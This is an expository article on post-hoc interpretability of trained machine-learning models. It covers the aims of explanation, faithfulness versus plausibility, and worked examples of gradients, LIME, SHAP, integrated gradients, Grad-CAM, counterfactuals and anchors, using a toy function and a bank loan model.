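# Post-hoc interpretability of trained machine-learning models: aims, methods and how they are tested

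## Explaining a model after training: the setting and the aims

Post-hoc interpretability is the practice of explaining a machine-learning model after training. Such a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. In a neural network, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and nobody can understand the result by following the arithmetic. Post-hoc methods leave the parameters unchanged and use the finished model to produce something a person can read, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a similar past case.

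Demand for explanations is strongest where models affect people's lives, as in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. The law now requires some explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of a right to explanation. Research on the subject has grown, but Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call the field pre-paradigmatic because researchers do not agree on what an explanation is or when a model counts as interpretable.

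### What a method receives and what it returns

Suppose a bank has trained a model *f* that uses five facts about an applicant: income, debt ratio (debt as a share of available credit), number of late payments, age of the oldest account, and postcode. The output *f*(*x*) is the estimated probability that applicant *x* will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.25. One applicant scores 0.31 and wants to know why.

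An explanation method receives *f* and usually *x*, and returns an explanation E(*f*, *x*). Günther and colleagues take *f* as given, regardless of how the bank arrived at it. Bordt and colleagues add a distribution D of inputs, because many methods compare the applicant with other applicants. They define an explanation as a "statistic of a function". It maps a function, a distribution and a point to a short vector of numbers, much as the mean or the median reduces a dataset to one number.

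This deflationary view is useful. The error rate of the bank's model is also a statistic of *f* in this sense, and so is the gap between its approval rates for men and women. No mathematical property distinguishes the statistics that count as explanations. A statistic matters as an explanation if it answers a question that somebody actually had, and Bordt and colleagues argue that for many popular methods nobody has made clear what that question is.

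Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. The least demanding need only its outputs. They alter an application, submit it and record the new score. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes these "model-agnostic" methods as a routine of sampling data, intervening on it, collecting the predictions and aggregating them. Other methods need gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount, so they work only if the model is differentiable. Methods made for neural networks may also read the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Some methods need training data, whatever access they have to the model. For example, a method that explains a refusal by pointing to similar past borrowers needs those borrowers' records.

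Secrecy can also limit access to a model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that their owners keep secret. Her example of a secret one is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. On her reading of its documentation, people could interpret the model if its owner published it. In the loan case, the bank's data scientist has every kind of access to *f*, but the applicant has only one output.

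Explanations of the same refusal can also take different forms. The entries below are invented, but each takes a form that a family of real methods produces.

| Form | What it might state about the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | The average score is 0.19; debt ratio adds 0.09, late payments add 0.05, income subtracts 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | With $1,000 less debt the score would have been 0.24, and the bank would have approved the loan |
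| Rule | The model refuses nearly everyone with a debt ratio above 60% and at least two late payments |
| Examples | Of the three past borrowers whom the model treats as most similar, two defaulted |
| Concept | An internal pattern that analysts have labelled "recent financial distress" raised the score |

The first row is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. It measures each contribution against a reference input, called the baseline, which here is the whole population of applicants. If the bank had compared this person with approved applicants only, the numbers would have been different, but neither set would be wrong.

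All five rows could be true and still give the applicant different ideas about what happened. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, imagine a hiring model for which a feature-importance analysis points to the candidate's education, while a counterfactual shows that changing the candidate's gender would have altered the outcome. The employer's choice of which explanation to send could matter legally.

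So the choice depends on who will read the explanation. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define explainability as relative to an audience, since what makes a model's functioning clear to one audience may not make it clear to another. The applicant has most use for the counterfactual, which suggests something to do. The data scientist wants to find faults in *f*, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank obeys the law. Bordt and colleagues doubt that one method can serve all of them. They expect explanations to help mainly experts, as most statistics do, except for counterfactuals, which a reader can interpret without training.

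Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns the model's output for one input, as in every row of the table except the rule, which covers a whole region of applicants. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole set or distribution of inputs, such as a curve showing how the predicted risk rises with the debt ratio, averaged over all applicants. Neither kind can replace the other. Postcode may matter little on average and still decide this one case, and a local explanation may not hold for even a slightly different input. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, which is a feature attribution for an image drawn as a heat map over its pixels.

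### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose the data scientist finds that living in a certain postcode raises the predicted risk. That is a fact about *f*. The claim that something about the place causes people to default is different and much stronger.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate explanation of a reliable model does not necessarily describe the process in the world that the model approximates. The explanation itself approximates only the model. Researchers can check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and can check the explanation by comparing it with the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both checks would not show that the explanation describes the process, because the first check uses only the process's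 outcomes, not its structure, and the second uses only the model.

For example, people in one postcode may be missing payments because a local factory closed and they lost their jobs. The data has no column for job losses, so the model uses postcode instead. It predicts well, and a correct explanation reports a large contribution from postcode, so both checks pass. Finding out about the factory closure takes other evidence, such as employment records or an interview.

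Oh and Jin give explanations a smaller role in science. They argue that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but only when independent theory or further tests give a reason to take it seriously. Their argument is hard to fault for claims about causes or mechanisms, but, as they acknowledge, it does not apply to prediction. *Methods Overview* argues for a larger role, in which global methods can reveal properties of the data when the model performs well. The two positions are compatible as long as "properties of the data" means associations.

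Answering some questions about a model's output requires facts from outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh discuss a healthcare algorithm that underestimates the needs of a racial group. A feature attribution would point to low past spending on care, but it would not show that members of the group spent little because they could not afford treatment. In the loan case, a correct explanation might include only the fact that the applicant's oldest account is recent, and not that she has no older account because banks used to turn away people like her.

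### Models that people can read directly

The bank might avoid most of these difficulties by using a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model may be transparent: a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure is understood well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. Credit scoring already has models of roughly this sort. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and that FICO gives interpretability as a reason.

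Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in themselves. Her case is partly logical and partly empirical. The logical argument is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. For example, if a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the trained one, agrees with the original in 90% of cases, someone reading a single explanation cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

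A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same features. In the data Rudin examined, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could imitate a re-arrest model fairly well by using race, even though that model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly assumed that a surrogate uses the same features as the original model when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

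Rudin's empirical claim is that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A loan application is also structured data with meaningful features, so her objection applies to the bank, which might lose little accuracy by using a simple model.

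The logical part of the argument works against surrogates, which are meant to reproduce the model's behaviour, but not against counterfactuals, which are not. A counterfactual gives the output of *f* for one altered application, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting that application. It can be exactly true while leaving nearly all of *f* undescribed. *Methods Overview* accordingly rates counterfactuals above surrogates and other attribution methods for justifying single decisions. Rudin separately objects that the "minimal" change differs from person to person and that a counterfactual explanation ignores whatever lies outside the database.

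Defenders of post-hoc methods usually reply that many current models have no readable equivalent. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept in *Position* that large language models and other foundation models (those that serve as a base for many tasks) have no known interpretable-by-design forms. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools for these models. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) add in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that most firms lack the expertise to build a custom readable model and buy a pre-trained one instead.

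The 2024 paper also criticizes models described as readable by design. Often only one component is readable, and the rest of the network is opaque. Attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each intermediate representation, are a well-known example. People read them as the importance of each word, but earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words into each representation.

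The company Guide Labs has now challenged the reply about language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the company's Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained from the start to route its predictions through labelled concepts. The score for each output word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts, plus an explicitly reported remainder. Guide Labs assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts for the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

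These are a company's measurements of its own product. The paper also says that the model is not fully transparent, because the guarantee covers particular questions about inputs and concepts, not every neuron. The part below the concept layer is an ordinary large network that nobody can read. Steerling-8B therefore weakens the reply without refuting it, and it does not help explain the many opaque models already in use.

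### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whichever model the bank uses, an explanation can be wrong without its reader noticing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Suppose the bank writes to an applicant that "your income is too low", but income barely affected the score from *f* and most of it came from postcode. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A letter giving postcode as the main reason would be faithful, though many readers would think it absurd.

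People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but they can't check it against the model's logic, because they needed the explanation to understand that logic. This makes it easy to improve an explanation's plausibility instead of its accuracy. Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce misleading but plausible explanations, and compares this with admissions officers whose talk of "leadership" or "originality" has disguised racial or gender discrimination. The 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues treats false but convincing explanations as a danger in themselves, because they create unwarranted confidence in the model.

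Most definitions of faithfulness are informal. The Steerling paper offers a stricter one with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ must hold for some small tolerance ξ. For example, suppose an attribution assigns 0.09 to the debt ratio, meaning that removing the ratio would lower the score by 0.09. The score should then fall from 0.31 to about 0.22. If it falls only to 0.30, the attribution fails this condition.

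The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the altered input. If the bank leaves the debt ratio blank or enters zero, it may create an application unlike any in the training data. The new score would then reflect the model's unreliable behavior on unfamiliar inputs more than the role of the debt ratio. Madsen and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that standard post-hoc methods cannot guarantee both conditions. A company that sells the alternative has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem with blank fields is real.

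Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful. For example, "The model considered your financial history" is faithful but leaves out which parts of that history mattered.

### Five aims, and what would count as meeting them

A bank can measure how often its model is right without explaining the model's predictions. Lipton suggests that people want explanations when the score that training optimises differs from what they care about in practice. He finds five such concerns in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Three years later, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions and listed nine. They kept Lipton's five in slightly different words and added confidence, accessibility (letting non-experts take part in improving a model), interactivity and privacy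 awareness.

Causality appears on both lists, but it concerns the world rather than the model, and Oh and Jin's argument applies to it. The five aims that concern the model and its use are trustworthiness, transferability, informativeness, confidence and fairness. Lipton asks that any paper on post-hoc interpretability set a clear objective and give evidence that its explanations achieve it. Neither list includes tests for its aims, but one can describe what a test would look like for the loan model.

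Trustworthiness is the vaguest of the five. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as confidence that a model will act as intended on a given problem, and admit that it is hard to quantify. Lipton points out that if trust only means expecting good performance, an accurate model already deserves it and explanations add nothing. He suggests that we should care about which cases a model gets right. If it errs only where people also err, they can hand over control to it without expecting worse results. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust.

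A bank could still test a narrower version. It could give some loan officers the model's scores and others the scores with explanations, then check whether the second group overrules the model more often when the model is wrong and no more often when it is right. Asking officers whether they trust the model more would not be an adequate test, because a plausible but false explanation could produce the same answers. The bank would also have to use loans it had granted, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

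For Lipton, transferability concerns whether a model keeps working when conditions differ from those in the training data. In one of his examples, people improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which changes their credit score but not their ability to repay. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also consider the boundaries within which a model works, but they include a person's ability to reuse what the model has learned in another problem. An explanation would serve the aim of transferability if it let the data scientist predict a failure. For example, she might see how heavily *f* depends on the debt ratio and predict that its accuracy will drop once applicants start raising their limits. Later data would then confirm her prediction, while colleagues who saw only the accuracy figures would not have expected the drop.

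Informativeness is the most common aim among papers in the 2019 review, followed by transferability. Lipton uses the term for any useful information beyond the prediction itself. This information need not concern the model's inner workings, and a few similar past cases may be enough for a doctor or a loan officer. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the term for information about the problem at hand, and find that most papers seek the inner relations of the model. The natural test is whether the explanation lets a reader answer a question that the score alone does not. Someone who has read it should be able to predict what *f* would do with a somewhat different application better than someone who has not.

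Günther and colleagues express this idea mathematically. They start with all the functions that the bank's model might be, given what is known about it, and keep those that return 0.31 for this applicant. From these, they keep only the functions that would also have received the same explanation. If this second set is smaller than the first, they call the explanation non-trivial, because it has ruled out some functions. For the explanation to count as informative, the second set must also have lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. The test is useful because it identifies true explanations that give the reader no information.

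The lists differ most plainly on confidence. Lipton does not give it a heading but uses the word when discussing trust. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make it a separate goal, describe it as a generalisation of robustness and stability, and want an explainable model to carry information about "the confidence of its working regime". The phrase covers both whether the model behaves steadily and whether the explanation is stable, which are separate questions. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the run, the input or the model changes slightly.

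Good evidence for the model would be that *f* makes most of its errors among the applicants for whom the explanation signalled doubt. To test the explanation, the bank could rerun the method, or raise the applicant's income by ten dollars, and check that the stated reasons stay the same as long as the model's behaviour does. Two models with the same accuracy may work quite differently, which *Methods Overview* calls the Rashomon effect, so if the bank retrains *f* and the new model relies on other features, a faithful explanation ought to change. Stability alone does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a letter that always gave the debt ratio as the reason would also be stable.

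Fairness means much the same in both lists, though Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe explanations as a capacity to "reach and guarantee" it, which is a demanding aim. Bordt and colleagues object that fairness measures already exist. If the bank wants to know whether it approves men and women at different rates, it should calculate those rates rather than try to infer the answer from feature scores. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations may help to find out *why* a model is unfair.

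There is a good partial answer to them. Madsen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a fairness measure requires data on the attribute in question, and firms often cannot obtain data on race or disability. Nor can anyone list every unfair criterion beforehand. Investigators found that a hospital hiring people to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with computer programming experience, a requirement that no standard fairness measure tests for. An explanation would have helped make the bank's model fairer if it drew the bank's attention to postcode, a count of approvals then confirmed that the model disadvantaged a group, and the disparity shrank after the bank changed the model.

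Lipton adds a requirement that the later list omits. An explanation owed to a person should rest on falsifiable claims, and there should be a way to contest them and change the decision if they are false. For the refused applicant, evidence that this requirement is met would be an appeal that succeeds because the reason in the letter was wrong.

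## Local methods: explaining one prediction

The local methods in common use differ mostly in what they compare the input with, which is easiest to see on a model small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The term is zero if either feature is zero, so neither feature produced those 4 units alone. The methods below differ mostly in how they handle those units.

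### The gradient

The gradient of *f* at *x* has one rate of change, or partial derivative, per feature. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + 4x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 2 + 4x₁, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (5, 6). If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.99, the output drops by 0.05, to 6.95.

These numbers are slopes, not shares of the output. They add up to 11 because the interaction counts in full towards both features. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, but this changes nothing here because both values are 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these products add up to the right total only when the model is linear.

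The gradient needs no reference input and leaves the user only a few choices, but these affect the result. The user chooses whether to differentiate the final probability or the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and whether to keep the signs of the derivatives or show only their sizes, as many saliency maps do. The ranking of inputs also depends on their units. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the derivative for income becomes a thousand times larger, and income may overtake the debt ratio even though the model's decisions are the same.

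A more serious difficulty is that the gradient misses a feature's effect when the function has levelled off at the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Suppose the bank's model similarly stops raising the risk once the debt ratio passes 80%. An applicant at 90% would get a gradient of zero for the debt ratio, even if she was refused because of her debts. The zero is correct, since a slightly smaller debt would not help her, but she probably wanted to know why she was refused.

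### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around one input, using only the model's outputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that one can switch on or off. For a text these are its words. For an image they are patches of similar pixels, and switching a patch off means painting it grey.
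2. Create altered inputs *z* by switching off random sets of components. Write *z*′ for the matching list of ones and zeros.
3. Run the model on every altered input and record *f*(*z*).
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Find the linear function *g* that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² while using at most *K* components. LIME selects the *K* components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

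The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. In an example from *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Zhou, 2023), a classifier gives the sentence "It's good and beautiful" a score of 0.95 for positive sentiment, and 0.89 when "beautiful" is removed. It gives "beautiful" alone 0.90 and an empty sentence 0.49. The word therefore adds 0.41 to an empty sentence but only 0.06 to one that already contains "good". LIME gives the word a single coefficient, which is a compromise between such differences, and the weights π determine which of them count most.

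Suppose switching a feature off in the two-feature model means setting it to 0. There are four possible inputs, the corners of a square, with outputs f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 7. No plane passes through all four points. If all corners have equal weight and the fit may use both features, the best plane is g = −1 + 3z₁ + 4z₂. It is off by exactly 1 at every corner, including the input being explained, where it predicts 6 instead of 7.

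In a narrower neighbourhood, LIME's formula with straight-line distance gives weight q to a corner with one feature off and q² to the corner with both off. The coefficients become 5 − 4q/(1 + q) and 6 − 4q/(1 + q). For q = 1 they are 3 and 4, and for q = 1/3 they are 4 and 5. As q approaches zero, they approach 5 and 6, which match the gradient. The user can get any pair in between by adjusting σ, and each pair is the best fit for its own neighbourhood.

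LIME's coefficients describe the linear rule that best approximates *f* across a neighbourhood the user defines by choosing the components, the meaning of "off", the distance, σ, *K* and the number of samples. In the example, setting *K* to 1 would remove x₁ from the explanation. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

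Random sampling adds a different difficulty. The bank could run its five-feature model on all 32 on/off combinations, but a long text has too many combinations to run them all. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A user can check by running LIME twice. The error of the fit is also available without extra computation, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing an estimate of it with the explanation. A reader who knew that the plane missed every corner by 1 would at least suspect an interaction.

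### Shapley values and SHAP

The sentiment example raises the question of whether to measure a word's effect before or after the other words are present. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley answered a similar question about dividing a team's earnings among its members. He considered every order in which the members could join, credited each member with the increase in earnings on joining, and averaged each member's credit over all the orders.

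For a model, the members are the features and the earnings are its output. Let v(S) stand for the output when only the features in the set S are known. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain *i*. The second bracket is the increase when *i* joins S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before *i* in a random order.

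With (0, 0) as the reference input, an unknown feature is set to 0. If x₁ is included first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ is included first, it adds 2 and x₁ then adds 5. The averages are 3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The 4 units of interaction are counted towards whichever feature is included last, so on average each feature gets half.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the starting point, which in this example is 7 − 0. The invented scores for the refused applicant likewise add up to the difference between her score and the average. Shapley also proved that his division is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

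The formula leaves v open, however, and most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which replaces the missing output with an average. There are two ways to take it:

- Conditional averaging uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among inputs that share the known values.
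- Marginal averaging uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic.

The conditional and marginal averages agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average. To make it computable, they offer independence as a simplifying assumption, which turns it into the marginal average. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP, the variant that works for any model, uses the marginal average by default. A user who reads only the definition may therefore think the software computes the conditional average.

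Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time. The average output is then 3.5, which leaves 3.5 units to divide between the features. Marginal averaging gives 1.5 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, but it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Conditional averaging gives 1.75 to each, because knowing either feature reveals the other. If the model is instead f = x₁, marginal averaging gives (0.5, 0), while conditional averaging gives (0.25, 0.25) and so credits x₂, which the model does not use.

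Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal averaging for almost every use, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind, object that marginal averaging tests the model on inputs it will never receive. The bank should choose based on the question it wants to answer. An auditor who wants to know whether *f* uses postcode needs marginal averaging, since the conditional version could report a contribution from postcode merely because postcode correlates with income. The objection about unrealistic inputs still applies in this case. Someone who wants to know how far learning an applicant's postcode should shift the expected score needs the conditional version.

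Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of features, which means 32 sets for the loan model's five features and over a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by sampling sets and fitting a weighted linear function, as LIME does. A set of size *s* out of *M* features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s)·s·(M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With five features, sets of one or four features get 0.2 each and sets of two or three get about 0.07. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match v exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit over all sets with these weights returns the Shapley values.

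In the example, the fitted plane is 3z₁ + 4z₂. It has the same slopes as LIME's fit with equal weights, but it is exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and wrong by 2 at the other two corners, whereas LIME's plane was wrong by 1 at all four corners. With more than two features, the slopes would generally differ too. For models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly without sampling. It too has more than one version, depending on how it averages over the missing features.

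### Integrated gradients

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients divide the difference between the output at *x* and the output at a reference input *x*′. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method for neural networks, where gradients are cheap. It moves from *x*′ to *x* in a straight line, averages each derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

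IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The derivative for x₁ there is 1 + 4α, which averages 3, and the derivative for x₂ is 2 + 4α, which averages 4. Both features change by 1, so their contributions are 3 and 4. Such contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Averaging the slope solves the problem with the flat function from the gradient section. Between 0 and 2, the function's slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x its full contribution of 1.

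In practice, the software sums gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add points if the two differ. This check, which many methods lack, catches numerical errors but doesn't establish whether the reference was sensible.

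Integrated gradients agree with Shapley values in the example because the function has a simple form. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for f = min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what further fact about the function could decide between the two.

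The user has to choose the reference and, in principle, the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image. But because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel compared with a black reference gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the network uses colour to recognise a black cat. Other researchers use a blurred copy of the image or average over many training images, and each choice defines "absence" differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend a straight path with axioms, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and supply new axioms.

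Sundararajan and colleagues also describe a case in which the method helped expose a design flaw. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, the method assigned identical contributions to several atoms even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

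### Grad-CAM

For images, a pixel-level map is often too detailed to read and not specific enough to one class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which an earlier pixel-level method draws nearly the same map for "cat" and for "dog". Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a channel, a grid of activations that records where its pattern occurs.

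Let *y* be the network's score for the chosen class, before conversion to a probability, and let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel *k* at position (i, j). Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average of its gradients over all *Z* positions. It then adds up the weighted channels at every position and replaces negative results with zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

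Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.3, and the map shows 1.3. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −0.8, and the map shows 0 because negative sums are set to zero. The map indicates where the chosen layer responds to patterns that, on average over the image, raise the score for the chosen class.

The user chooses the class and the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where patterns resemble parts of objects, and report that earlier layers separate the classes less well. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks they tested, the last layer has 14 × 14 positions, so each position covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The map can show where a cat is without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat". When the researchers multiplied the map by a finer, pixel-level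 one, the cat's stripes became visible.

Grad-CAM needs no reference input, and its values do not add up to the score. Averaging the gradients can also mislead, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. If a channel raises the class score in one corner but has no effect in another, both corners can still be highlighted. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that drops the averaging for this reason.

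### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose counterfactuals as the explanation to give people affected by an automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. In general, the method searches for an altered input *x*′ that produces the desired output and lies as close as possible to *x*:

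minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired output

The search requires no knowledge of the model's internals or of causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to describing a person's beliefs. If someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not have trusted him otherwise, whether or not astrology is valid.

The answer depends heavily on the distance *d*. Suppose a user of the two-feature model wants to bring the output down from 7 to 5. The user can reduce x₂ alone to 2/3, reduce x₁ alone to 0.6, or reduce x₁ to about 0.83 and x₂ to about 0.78. The change to x₂ alone is nearest if *d* is the sum of the changes (0.33), but the joint change is nearest if *d* is the straight-line distance (0.27). With real features, the user must also decide how many dollars of income count as the same distance as one late payment.

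The closest counterfactual may require a change the applicant cannot make. She cannot speed up the aging of her oldest account, for example, so the bank might exclude that feature from the search. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, and changing some features together, such as income and career, so that the altered case is realistic.

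Their definition holds all other variables constant, which the applicant may be unable to do. If she reaches £45,000 by moving to an expensive city, her postcode changes and her debts may grow, and the model may refuse her again. The original statement about *f* would still be true, because it described the model's output with those variables held constant, not the result of her next application.

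### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that, when satisfied, keeps the model's prediction almost fixed whatever values the other features take. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presents an early version. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as *x*, the input being explained, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the method's output as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

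In the example, an output above 5 counts as "high" and the four corners are equally likely. The rule "x₁ = 1" covers half of the corners, but only half of those are high. The rule "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" has perfect precision but covers only a quarter of the corners.

Besides τ and δ, the user chooses how to generate the inputs on which the method estimates precision. LIME and the anchors method both alter the input, but in different ways. For text, according to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, while the anchors method treats each occurrence as a separate feature.

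### Several correct answers about one prediction

The attributions for f(1, 1) = 7 now look like this, with one addition:

| Method and setting | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 6 | Slopes of *f* at (1, 1) |
| LIME-style fit, very narrow neighbourhood | about 5 | about 6 | Slopes of the plane that imitates *f* close to (1, 1) |
| LIME-style fit, four corners weighted equally | 3 | 4 | Slopes of the plane that imitates *f* over the whole square |
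| Shapley values or integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | Shares of the rise from 0 to 7 |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | Shares of the rise from 2 to 7 |

The last row uses the reference (0, 1), at which the output is 2. The input and the reference have the same x₂, so x₂ cannot account for any of the difference in output, and x₁ gets all 5 units. x₂ is the more important feature in the other rows but has no importance here, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

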